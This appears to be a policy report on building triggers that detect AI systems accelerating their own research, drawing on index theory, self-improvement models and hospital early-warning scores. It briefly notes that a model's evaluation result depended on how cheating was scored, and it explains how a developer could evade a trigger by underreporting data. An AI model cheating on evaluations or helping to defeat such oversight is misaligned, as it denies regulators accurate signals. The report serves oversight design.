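The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all power means, a family in which a single exponent controls how much high scores can compensate for low ones. Mariani (2024) compared several power means on Human Development Index data for 2019 and found that the geometric mean's rankings were closest to those of the others. This makes it a reasonable compromise for ranking many countries, but a trigger compares one developer with a fixed threshold, and A's result changes completely between neighbouring members of the family.

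The OECD considers both the additive and the geometric forms unsuitable for goals that should not be traded off against each other. Munda and Nardo reach a similar conclusion, arguing that the aggregation must be non-compensatory if the weights are meant to express importance. They recommend methods that build on majority voting. *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*, a 2009 article in *Applied Economics*, develops such a framework and states all its assumptions.

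These methods compare cases in pairs and add up the weights of the indicators on which each case does better. With equal weights, A beats B by two signals to one. A's compute share is far lower, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the result. Munda and Nardo acknowledge this loss of information about size as a drawback of the method.

For a trigger, it is natural to compare the current readings with the list of signal thresholds. The method then fires when signals with more than half of the total weight have reached their thresholds. A designer who insists that weights mean importance therefore returns to a voting rule, which is 2-of-3 when three signals have equal weights.

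Signals are better compared with fixed thresholds than with their values at the previous review, because a rule that fires when most signals have risen can fire repeatedly even if the readings end where they began. In an illustrative case, three signals score (3, 2, 1) in one quarter, (1, 3, 2) in the next and (2, 1, 3) in the one after, then return to (3, 2, 1). Two of the three signals rise every quarter, so the rule fires three times in a row.

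### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) shows what can happen when an institution changes the mean. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used the index since 1990 to rank countries by life expectancy, education and income. As Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out, the index was the arithmetic mean of three scaled scores until 2010, when the UNDP switched to the geometric mean:

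$$H_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(I_{\text{life}} + I_{\text{school}} + I_{\text{income}}), \qquad H_{\text{new}} = (I_{\text{life}} \times I_{\text{school}} \times I_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

The UNDP wanted to stop treating the three dimensions as perfect substitutes. A defence of the change that PelicanWeb reposted argues that the less a country has of something, the more it should benefit from an improvement in it. Under the old formula, the value of an improvement did not depend on the starting level.

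In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, used the new formula to calculate how much extra income per person would keep a country's index constant if its people lived one year less. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the index, the amount was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of its mean income. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. The index would therefore have counted a policy that raised Zimbabwe's yearly income by $0.52 per person and shortened lives by a year as an improvement in human development.

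The Human Development Index's switch to the geometric mean lowered the value it placed on longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. A year of life in the richest country was now valued at more than 17,000 times as much as in the poorest, although income was only 460 times as high. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, added that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and that most users would not realise how much the weight on longevity in poor countries had fallen.

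The arithmetic meant to protect poor countries' weakest dimension caused the problem. Zimbabwe's income score was so close to zero that a few more cents of income raised it by a large proportion. An AI index would have the same weakness. On the scales used here, a rise in agent compute share from 1% to 2% doubles that signal's score and raises the geometric mean by 26%. The time horizon would have to grow from about 5 hours to 28 to raise the index as much (author's arithmetic). The bottom of each scale therefore needs as much thought as the threshold, because a small change in a signal near zero can affect the index more than a large change in another signal.

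Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI by arguing that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this contradicted Rodriguez's own argument for the reform, which was that the old index had the wrong trade-offs. Ravallion's position is safer for a trigger, because the trade-offs determine whether a company must stop work even if nobody has calculated them.

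However, an index with sensible trade-offs can still give unreasonable verdicts. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* examined Ravallion's proposed alternative to the HDI and found that it gave more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Anyone designing an index should therefore work out what each signal is worth in terms of the others and also score complete profiles such as A and B.

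### The best index for yes-or-no signals

If the signals only report whether they have fired, statistics supplies an index that needs no judgement about exchange rates. Chair and Varshney derived it in 1986 for networks of sensors. Each signal contributes the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable its report would be if the target condition held with how probable it would be if the condition did not hold. With hit rate *hᵢ* and false-alarm rate *fᵢ*, the index is

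$$\sum_{\text{fired}} \ln\frac{h_i}{f_i} \; + \sum_{\text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-h_i}{1-f_i}$$

The trigger fires when this sum reaches a threshold. If the signals' errors are independent, no other rule using the same reports has a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate.

| Signal (illustrative) | Adds when it fires | Adds when it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate 0.8, false-alarm rate 0.1 | 2.08 | −1.50 |
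| Hit rate 0.7, false-alarm rate 0.4 | 0.56 | −0.69 |

Silence counts as evidence too, and a good signal's silence counts for more than a poor one's.

Suppose a trigger has one strong signal, which fires with probability 0.8 during an acceleration and 0.1 otherwise. It also has two weak signals, for which these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. If only the strong signal fires, the log likelihood ratios sum to 2.08 − 0.69 − 0.69, or about 0.69, so these reports are twice as likely with an acceleration as without one. If both weak signals fire but the strong one does not, the sum is about −0.38, so the reports are evidence against an acceleration (author's arithmetic). A 2-of-3 rule would fire in the second case but not the first. With the index's threshold at zero, the weak signals never change the outcome, so the committee could stop collecting them.

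When all signals have the same quality, the index reduces to a k-of-n rule. For example, if each of three signals has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, the index is −0.93 when one signal fires and 2.65 when two fire, so any threshold between those values gives a 2-of-3 rule (author's arithmetic).

To use the index, the designer must know the hit rate and false-alarm rate of every signal. The signals' errors must also be independent, or the sum will count a shared error several times. To set the threshold, the designer also needs the probability of an acceleration before the signals come in and an estimate of how harmful a missed acceleration is compared with a false alarm. If that probability is 10%, for example, a sum of 0.69 raises it only to about 18% (author's arithmetic).

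No past case provides hit rates for AI self-acceleration. Earlier years could in principle provide false-alarm rates, but they are of little use for a signal such as agent compute share, which was necessarily near zero before capable agents existed.

A wrong guess about error rates can reverse which pattern of signals looks more worrying. If the strong signal's false-alarm rate is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the sum when it fires alone falls from 0.69 to −0.41. The two weak signals firing together then give −0.13, which makes them the more worrying pattern (author's arithmetic). For now, the formula is best used to test opinions. If a committee member wants one signal to count three times as much as another, the committee can ask what error rates would justify that.

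### What models of self-acceleration imply

Two mathematical models from 2026 describe how AI research could feed on itself, and both bear on whether an index should add its parts or multiply them. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the idea of a reproduction number, familiar from epidemics. A small improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, which produces further improvement. The process amplifies itself if each round returns more than it loses as research gets harder:

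$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

Here *a* is the gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI capability, *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and so reaches the next system, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress becomes harder as capability rises.

The formula multiplies *a* by *χ* and divides by *σ*. One of Burtsev's scenarios starts with *a* = 3, *χ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 2, which gives 0.75, so improvements die away. If *χ* were 0.8, the result would be 1.2 and they would grow (author's arithmetic). If *χ* were zero, because no AI-generated improvement ever reached the next model, the result would be zero however large *a* was, whereas in an arithmetic mean a large enough *a* could always make up for it.

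Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a closely related condition from economics. They work with elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given capability requires, affects its own growth in two ways. Existing discoveries make further ones easier or harder directly, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find new algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself, with human labour and computing power held fixed, if

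$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{capability}\rightarrow\text{discovery}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{efficiency}\rightarrow\text{capability}} > 1$$

The model multiplies the elasticities along each loop, then adds the results across loops. A broken link therefore disables only its own loop, and a strong loop can make up for a weak one. The full version of the model adds loops in which AI earns money that pays for more computing power and data. For illustration, a company with a research loop of strength 0.6 and economic loops with a combined strength of 0.5 could meet the condition, although neither would be enough alone.

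To estimate the research loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three factors:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{response of research effort to capability} \times \text{response of capability to efficiency} > 1$$

They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The middle factor then has to exceed about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

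Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Even if that figure were correct, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point, roughly 0.6 of what a self-sustaining acceleration needs (author's arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think that the return per point has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration soon.

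In their model, agents' computing power enters the product through the middle factor. Under some simplifying assumptions, this factor equals a constant times the share of research spending that goes on running AI for research. Older estimates put the constant between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the share would have to reach about 51% for the loop to sustain itself, and at 0.15 even 100% would fall just short (author's arithmetic). These figures shouldn't become a threshold, because the constant comes from two separate studies of older models with different tasks. Total research spending also includes salaries and experiments, so the share will be lower than the agent compute share used elsewhere. There is no public data on it, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

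Bottlenecks can make the combination stricter than a simple product. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two necessary algorithms whose computing costs add up, and AI improves only one of them:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Overall efficiency *A* can't exceed *A*₁, however good the second algorithm becomes. Progress speeds up and then stalls, for the same reason that instant coding would not make research instant. The harmonic mean, which has this form, gives profile A a score of 0.32, between its geometric mean and its minimum (author's arithmetic).

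The models therefore support multiplying the factors within one loop and adding the results for separate loops. They don't justify taking the geometric mean of the time horizon, research speedup and agent compute share, because most of the factors in the models are responses, such as how much extra research each extra point of capability brings, whereas the time horizon and the speedup are levels. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, since more researchers or chips can speed up research without strengthening the loop, and a newly self-amplifying process may at first be too slow to notice.

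The trigger must also detect acceleration that falls short of self-amplification. In a Burtsev scenario where the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, AI still shortens the time to the highest capability mark from 96 years to 74. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that AI can substantially speed up its own development without a runaway process. An index that fired only when the product passed 1 would miss all such acceleration, though it could trigger a stronger response if the factors could be measured.

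A government would also have to decide whether to measure the factors for each company or for the whole industry. In Burtsev's model, improvements spread between companies through published research, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and each passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other, the pair has a combined number of 1.1 (illustrative; author's arithmetic). Separate indices for the two companies would both stay below 1 even though the industry was amplifying its own progress.

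Burtsev notes that existing evidence doesn't separately identify *a*, *χ* or *σ*. For their own condition, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the inputs, above all the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the division of research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and direct measures of how much models contribute to research. They suggest a randomised trial that measures how much more research people complete with a slightly more capable model. This would estimate the middle factor directly, unlike a comparison of work with and without AI.

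## Adding hard floors, overrides and stages

Profile A scores 0.95 on coding, 0.60 on research speedup and 0.15 on agent compute share. It activates the trigger under the arithmetic index but not under the geometric one. A designer who disagrees with either result can keep the formula and make an exception for one signal.

### Floors and overrides

A hard floor is a minimum value for one signal. If the signal is below it, the trigger cannot fire, whatever the other signals' values. Suppose the designer sets a floor of 0.20 on compute share, which corresponds to 10% of the company's computing power on the earlier scale. Profile A has a share of 7.5%, so the floor blocks the trigger even though the arithmetic index is 0.57, above its threshold of 0.5.

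An override lets a single signal fire the trigger by reaching a set level, whatever the values of the other signals. If the override for coding is set at 0.90, which corresponds to a time horizon of about 42 hours, profile A fires the trigger even though its geometric index is 0.44 (author's arithmetic).

Floors and overrides are easy to confuse in a draft. "The trigger requires a compute share of 10%" creates a floor, while "a compute share of 10% is enough for the trigger" creates an override. A floor adds an "and" to the rule, which reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. An override adds an "or", which has the opposite effect.

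If a trigger has both, the text must also settle which one wins. With *R* for the main rule, *F* for passing the floor and *O* for reaching the override level, the two possibilities are

$$(R \ \text{and}\ F)\ \text{or}\ O \qquad\qquad (R \ \text{or}\ O)\ \text{and}\ F$$

Profile A triggers the first version of the rule but not the second, because it reaches the override level for coding and its compute share is below the floor.

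### Effects on the error rates

The 2-of-3 rule with the usual illustrative signals has a hit rate of 0.896 and a false-alarm rate of 0.028. Suppose the designer adds an override on a separate, independent signal that reaches its override level in 1% of ordinary reviews and 30% of accelerations. The trigger now fires if either the vote or the override does, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.972 × 0.99, or about 0.038. Over four independent quarterly reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 11% to 14%.

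Suppose the designer instead adds a floor on a separate signal, and that signal clears the floor in 90% of accelerations and 50% of ordinary reviews. The hit rate falls to 0.896 × 0.9, or about 0.81, so the share of accelerations that the trigger misses nearly doubles.

Designers often put the exception on a signal that already has a vote, so the exception is not independent of the vote. A reading above the override level has also crossed the ordinary threshold, so the override changes the outcome only when neither of the other signals has fired. This happens in 81% of ordinary reviews but only 4% of accelerations. Likewise, a floor on a voting signal changes the outcome only when that signal is below the floor and both others have fired.

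| Rule (illustrative; author's arithmetic) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| With an override on a separate signal | 0.927 | 0.038 |
| With an override on a voting signal | 0.908 | 0.036 |
| With a floor on a separate signal | 0.806 | 0.014 |
| With a floor on a voting signal | 0.832 | 0.023 |

An override on a voting signal increases false alarms by 29% but catches only 1.3% more accelerations, because a real acceleration usually makes the other signals fire too.

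### The National Early Warning Score

Hospitals have used an index with an override since 2012, when the Royal College of Physicians in London introduced the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to identify patients whose condition is getting worse. Nurses give 0 to 3 points for each of six vital signs (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature), depending on how abnormal it is. They add 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The total determines the response, but 3 points for any single sign also raise an alert. Several research teams have counted the extra alerts this override causes.

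The designers added the second alert because they feared staff would otherwise ignore a single extreme reading when the total was low. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), they expected this combination to be very unusual.

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values*, examined 942,887 sets of vital signs from hospitals in Portsmouth. In 3.8% of them, one sign scored 3 but the total was only 3 or 4. The researchers then calculated how many alerts each rule would have raised, and how many deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care would have followed an alert within 24 hours.

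Alerting on a total of 5 or more would have produced 220 alerts a day and caught 2.99 of these outcomes. Adding the single-sign alert would have increased alerts by 40%, to 307 a day, and detections by 3%, to 3.08.

Later studies found the same imbalance. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) used the first score of each day for patients in a Birmingham hospital and counted deaths and intensive care admissions. *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)* (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,990 visits to an emergency department in Sheffield and counted patients who needed urgent treatment. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

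| Study | Alerts: total only → with single-sign alert | Detections: total only → with single-sign alert | Alerts per detection, total only | Extra alerts per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and colleagues (per day) | 220 → 307 | 2.99 → 3.08 | 74 | about 970 |
| Pankhurst and colleagues | 13,793 → 21,833 | 268 → 288 | 51 | 402 |
| Goodacre and colleagues | 330 → 526 | 85 → 98 | 4 | 15 |

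The override raised the hit rate from 46% to 50% in Birmingham and from 52% to 60% in Sheffield, and increased alerts by almost 60% in both. The Sheffield ratios are much lower mainly because needing urgent treatment is far more common than dying or entering intensive care within a day.

*Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions Using Patterns of National Early Warning Scores*, by Forster, McKeever and colleagues, studied respiratory patients in Nottingham. The single-sign alert raised the hit rate for death within 24 hours from 0.87 to 0.89 and the false-alarm rate from 0.28 to 0.33.

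These studies may underestimate the benefit of the override. Jarvis and colleagues note that staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and that one extreme sign may have worried them more than several mild ones. If so, staff may have treated some patients with one extreme sign before anything went wrong, which would make the override look less useful.

*Physiological deterioration prior to in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Gonem, Draicchio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 374 cardiac arrests in Nottingham. In 126 cases, the patient's vital signs had justified an urgent assessment before the arrest. NEWS alerted staff in 106 of these, including 13 in which only the single-sign alert fired. Without the single-sign alert, NEWS would have missed 33 cases instead of 20 (author's arithmetic). But because every patient in the study had a cardiac arrest, it can't show how many false alarms came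 with those 13 detections.

The override could be reasonable but set at too low a level. The odds of a bad outcome were about a quarter as high for patients with a total of 3, all from one sign, as for patients with a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest moving each sign's override to a more extreme level, perhaps one where the risk matches that of a total of 5. Staff could instead check patients with a 3 from one sign more often, without calling a doctor.

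The Royal College of Physicians cited these findings when it revised the score in 2017. It kept the single-sign alert but stopped treating it as equal to a total of 5. The responses below come from the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), and the continuous monitoring comes from its *Additional guidance*.

| Score | Monitoring | Response |
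|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine |
| 1–4 | At least every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 for a single sign | At least hourly | The medical team reviews the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | Urgent assessment |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Urgent or emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

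Hospitals don't always preserve the distinction. The Sheffield system flagged a total of 5 and a single score of 3 for the same urgent response, and Forster and colleagues report that clinicians treated the two alike. If an AI trigger's response to an override is weaker than its response to a high total, the weaker response should therefore have its own name and procedure.

A more radical view is that hospitals should abandon the total score. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* claims that single signs outperform NEWS, partly because they trigger a response at a lower threshold. The Royal College of Physicians cites systematic reviews that reached the opposite conclusion. A lower threshold would catch more patients under either system, so a fair comparison would hold the number of alerts constant.

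Better detection also doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that 93.5% of scores of 5 or more in one respiratory unit did not directly lead to a medical escalation. A systematic review, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, found only low-certainty evidence that using the score reduces deaths in hospital. The apparent improvement came from uncontrolled studies that compared hospitals before and after they introduced the score.

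### Choosing an override level for AI

The advice to choose a more extreme override level is harder to follow for AI, because extreme readings are often the least reliable. METR trusted its earlier task suite only up to 16 hours, well below an override level of 42 hours. Whether the override fired for GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how METR scored cheating.

One solution is to let an extreme reading raise the response by one step. Primary Care Notebook describes such a rule for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A NEWS total of 5 or 6 normally means moderate risk, but a score of 3 on a single sign raises it to high. With a total of 3 or 4, a 3 on one sign raises the risk only to moderate. An AI trigger could work similarly. A 42-hour time horizon with no other warning could lead to an inspection and a repeat of the test. If outside evaluators were already in the company,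 the same reading could lead to limits on training.

### Building a staged trigger

A staged trigger pairs a series of rules with increasingly strong responses, because people will accept more false alarms when the response is light. The simplest version applies the any-of, 2-of-3 and all-of rules to the same signals and thresholds. The table shows how often each stage would be the highest one reached, using the probabilities from the three-signal example (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

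| Highest stage reached | Response | Accelerations | Ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal has fired | Routine reviews | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Any-of | Inspection of the company's records | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| 2-of-3 | Regular reporting or outside evaluators | 38.4% | 2.7% |
| All-of | Limits on training | 51.2% | 0.1% |

The illustrative readings used earlier, which fire two of the three signals, would bring in outside evaluators without limiting training.

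The last stage of this version misses almost half of accelerations. A better rule for limiting training could require both a 2-of-3 vote and confirmation from the evaluators. If the evaluators confirm 90% of real accelerations and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, this rule has a hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.0014 (illustrative; author's arithmetic). The all-of rule has nearly the same false-alarm rate but a hit rate of only 0.51. The advantage depends on the evaluators making different errors from the signals, so they need access to more than the same benchmarks and company surveys.

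The stages also give people time to prepare. If the signals cross their thresholds at months 0, 5 and 11, as in the earlier example, inspectors have five months to examine the company's records before the second signal crosses. They can check how the company classifies its agents' computing power and repeat a doubtful test. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, that work wouldn't begin until month 5.

Each stage should also set the interval until the next reading, as NEWS does. A company might face quarterly reviews at first and monthly reviews after the first signal fires. More frequent reviews shorten delays but produce more alerts. In the Birmingham study, counting only the first score of each day would have produced 5.3 alerts per 100 patients per day, while counting every score would have produced 37.6. This was partly because staff measured sicker patients more often, so the same patients set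 off repeated alerts. The Royal College of Physicians' later guidance refers to a score of 5 or 6 that is "new for the patient". An AI trigger could similarly count a continuing alert as one event.

The responding agency needs enough staff to handle the alerts. Forster, McKeever and Shaw (2022), in *Effect of implementing the NEWS2 escalation protocol*, found that recorded calls to registrars, the more senior doctors on the medical team, trebled to over 3,000 a month when Nottingham's hospitals replaced their local score with NEWS2 in June 2019. For AI, reviewing ten companies quarterly under an any-of rule would cause about 11 unnecessary inspections in an ordinary year (illustrative; author's arithmetic). If the agency can handle only five, the first stage needs stricter thresholds or fewer signals.

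### Standing down

A trigger also needs a rule for ending the response. If the response ends as soon as the index falls below the level that started it, small errors can turn it on and off repeatedly. Suppose the index is 0.52, 0.49, 0.51, 0.47, 0.39 and 0.38 in successive quarters. With a single threshold of 0.50, the response starts, stops, starts again and stops again within a year.

A lower exit level prevents this flicker. The designer could have the trigger fire at 0.50 but end the response only after two consecutive readings below 0.40. With the same readings, the trigger would then fire once, in the first quarter, and the response would end in the sixth.

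The gap between the two levels should be larger than the usual measurement error. In the earlier example, uncertainty about the time horizon alone could lower an index of 0.48 to 0.41, so a gap of 0.02 would do little to prevent switching caused by error. If the true index is at the entry level and the errors are independent and normally distributed, a single-threshold trigger changes state at half of all reviews on average. With an exit level two standard deviations lower, a reading falls below it only 2.3% of the time, and both readings in a given consecutive pair do so about 0.05% of the time (author's arithmetic).

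In a k-of-n rule, each signal needs its own exit level. With a single threshold of 13 hours, METR's correction of its Claude Opus 4.6 estimate to about 12 hours would have cancelled the vote, but an exit level of 10 hours would have preserved it. A documented mistake is different from ordinary noise, so the rule should let an independent body cancel a vote at once if the corrected reading would never have fired the signal.

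A minimum duration keeps the response in force for a stated time, even if the readings improve. This gives evaluators time to finish their work, but it also prolongs false alarms. If reviews are independent and each response must last two quarters, a 2-of-3 trigger is active in about 5.5% of ordinary quarters instead of 2.8%, and an any-of trigger in 47% instead of 27% (illustrative; author's arithmetic). An inspection should therefore end when the inspectors have their answer, while reporting and the use of outside evaluators can have a fixed minimum term.

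A rule can also require the signals to last for a minimum time before the trigger fires, like the "several months" in OpenAI's Critical level. This delays the response, so it suits limits on training better than an inspection.

Including past scores in a trigger can sometimes reduce alerts without missing more cases. Forster and colleagues added each patient's highest score from the preceding 24 hours to the current score. They compared alerting when this sum reached 12 with the usual rule of alerting when the current score reached 5. Under the new rule, a patient whose score has fallen from 7 to 5 still causes an alert, but one whose score has stayed at 5 does not. In a second group of patients, the new rule produced 9.2% fewer alerts without lowering the hit rate for death within 24 hours. An AI index could include its recent maximum in the same way, although nobody has the data to choose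 a threshold.

The response can lower the readings. Limits on training mean fewer new models, so growth of the capability index will probably slow even if the company's agents are as capable as before. If the trigger lifted the limits for that reason, training would resume and the trigger might soon fire again. NEWS partly avoids this problem by giving 2 points for extra oxygen, so a patient whose oxygen level looks normal only because of treatment still scores above zero. An AI trigger should likewise lift limits on training only after evaluators have checked what would happen without them. It can then step down to reporting, and later to routine reviews.

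### How floors fail

A floor prevents the trigger from firing unless one particular signal reaches a minimum, so an error in that signal can block the whole trigger. The danger is greatest when a developer controls the reading. By keeping its reported agent compute share low, a company can reduce the hit rate of a plain 2-of-3 trigger to 0.64, or to zero if the trigger also has a floor on compute share (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

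Missing data create the same problem. If a missing reading counts as below the floor, a company can block the trigger by withholding one number. It is safer to count a missing reading as meeting the floor.

Even when a signal is reported honestly and measured accurately, it can stop distinguishing accelerations from ordinary periods. A floor of two hours on the time horizon might once have excluded weak models, but it does nothing once every leading model exceeds it. It is worse when a signal falls below its floor during a real acceleration. More efficient agents may need a smaller share of compute, and a benchmark near its maximum score can't show much further growth. A floor on compute share or benchmark growth would then block the trigger when it should fire. Because a blocked trigger raises no false alarms, its record looks excellent until it misses an acceleration.

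The oxygen signal in NEWS has a similar limit. NEWS gives 2 points for any amount of extra oxygen, so a patient who needs more and more oxygen can keep the same score. Half of the 20 cases that NEWS missed in the Nottingham cardiac arrest study mainly involved a new or rising need for oxygen.

A signal can also be irrelevant to some cases that need a response. In Sheffield, 18 of the 21 patients who needed emergency surgery had a NEWS total of 4 or less. A floor requiring a total of at least 5 before surgery would have blocked most of these necessary operations. Clinicians can look at the patient and ignore the score, but a regulator may not be free to ignore a floor in a legal trigger.

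A designer who still wants a floor should choose a signal that outsiders can measure and give the floor an expiry date, so it lapses unless someone shows it still works. The floor can also apply only to limits on training, which leaves inspections and evaluators available when the floor fails. Letting an override take precedence over the floor adds some protection, provided the developer doesn't control both signals. For profile A, an outside test of the 52-hour time horizon could then trigger an inspection even if the company reported a compute share of zero.

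## Choosing a rule from the costs of the two errors

Floors, overrides and changes to *k* all reduce one kind of error but increase the other. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how likely an acceleration was before anyone looked at the signals.

### Expected loss

If the target condition holds at a given review with probability *π*, the average loss per review is

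$$\text{expected loss} = (1-\pi) \times f \times \text{cost of a false alarm} \;+\; \pi \times m \times \text{cost of a missed warning}$$

Here *f* is the trigger's false-alarm rate and *m* is its miss rate, which is one minus the hit rate. The choice of rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a designer doesn't have to estimate either cost in dollars.

Suppose that *π* is 5%. The table uses the error rates from the three-signal example and gives losses as multiples of the loss from one false alarm (author's arithmetic).

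| Cost of a missed warning | Any-of | 2-of-3 | All-of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 0.258 | 0.032 | **0.025** |
| 10 times a false alarm | 0.261 | **0.079** | 0.245 |
| 100 times a false alarm | **0.297** | 0.547 | 2.441 |

Each rule is best in one row. To find where the best rule changes, compare two neighbouring rules. Moving from 2-of-3 to any-of raises the false-alarm rate by 0.243 and lowers the miss rate by 0.096. The two rules have the same expected loss when

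$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed warning}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{\text{rise in false-alarm rate}}{\text{fall in miss rate}} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.243}{0.096} \approx 48$$

The same calculation for all-of and 2-of-3 gives about 1.3. All-of is therefore best only if a miss is less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, 2-of-3 is best between 1.3 and 48 times, and any-of is best above that.

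A trigger is worth having only if a miss is between about 1/27 and 1,730 times as bad as a false alarm (author's arithmetic). Below that range it is better never to respond, and above it to respond all the time, because even the any-of rule misses too many accelerations.

The boundaries are very sensitive to the chance of an acceleration.

| Chance that the condition holds | All-of is best below | Any-of is best above |
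|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 250 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 48 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 2.5 |

Two committee members who agree on the costs of both errors can still want different rules if one thinks acceleration is unlikely and the other thinks it is already under way. A rule chosen when acceleration seemed unlikely also becomes too strict as evidence for it builds. The designer should record the assumed probability next to the rule so that a later committee can tell when that estimate is out of date.

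The boundaries also assume fixed signal thresholds. When a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a 2-of-3 rule with the loose thresholds from the earlier comparison has an expected loss of about 0.25, compared with 0.30 for an any-of rule with the original thresholds (illustrative; author's arithmetic). So a committee worried about missed warnings can keep its 2-of-3 rule and lower the thresholds.

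### How many alarms are true

When accelerations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the trigger is fairly accurate. With hit rate *h*, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

At a 5% chance per review, that share is about 16% for any-of, 63% for 2-of-3 and 96% for all-of. At a 1% chance, it falls to 4%, 24% and 84% (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

People who receive mostly false alarms may stop responding. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave volunteers a task while alarms went off, and varied the share of alarms that were true. Most volunteers responded to alarms at about the rate at which the alarms were true. If companies and officials responded to an AI trigger the same way, any-of, the rule with the highest hit rate, would lead to action in only 16%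 of accelerations, compared with 49% for all-of and 56% for 2-of-3 (illustrative; author's arithmetic).

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the share of recent warnings that were false was one standard deviation higher. But Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed people on the South Carolina coast who were ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore farther north. The first false alarm had little influence on whether they evacuated for the second hurricane.

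An AI trigger with quarterly reviews would fire about as rarely as hurricane evacuation orders, which is a reason to expect less alarm fatigue than in the laboratory. But a company that has lost weeks of work to a false alarm has good reason to lobby for higher thresholds, while a coastal family gains nothing by discrediting a hurricane warning. False alarms might therefore weaken the rule before anyone starts ignoring the alarms. Publishing the expected share of false alarms in advance is one partial remedy. If five out of six inspections are expected to find nothing, a clean result doesn't discredit the trigger.

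### How the response sets the cost

A false alarm is as harmful as the response it triggers. An inspection does less harm than a halt because research can continue, but it still takes staff time and exposes some confidential information. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi observes that AI companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly because protecting intellectual property makes that access expensive and annoying to provide.

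The best recent account of what slower responses cost comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law and lists steps that Anthropic has already taken. Three of these measures have a stated length:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next models from November until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to protect the model weights better and improve alignment.
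- Each time Anthropic finishes training a frontier-advancing model, it will wait 14 days before using that model in capability research, meaning work on making later models more capable.
- A law would impose a similar waiting period on every frontier company, initially 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

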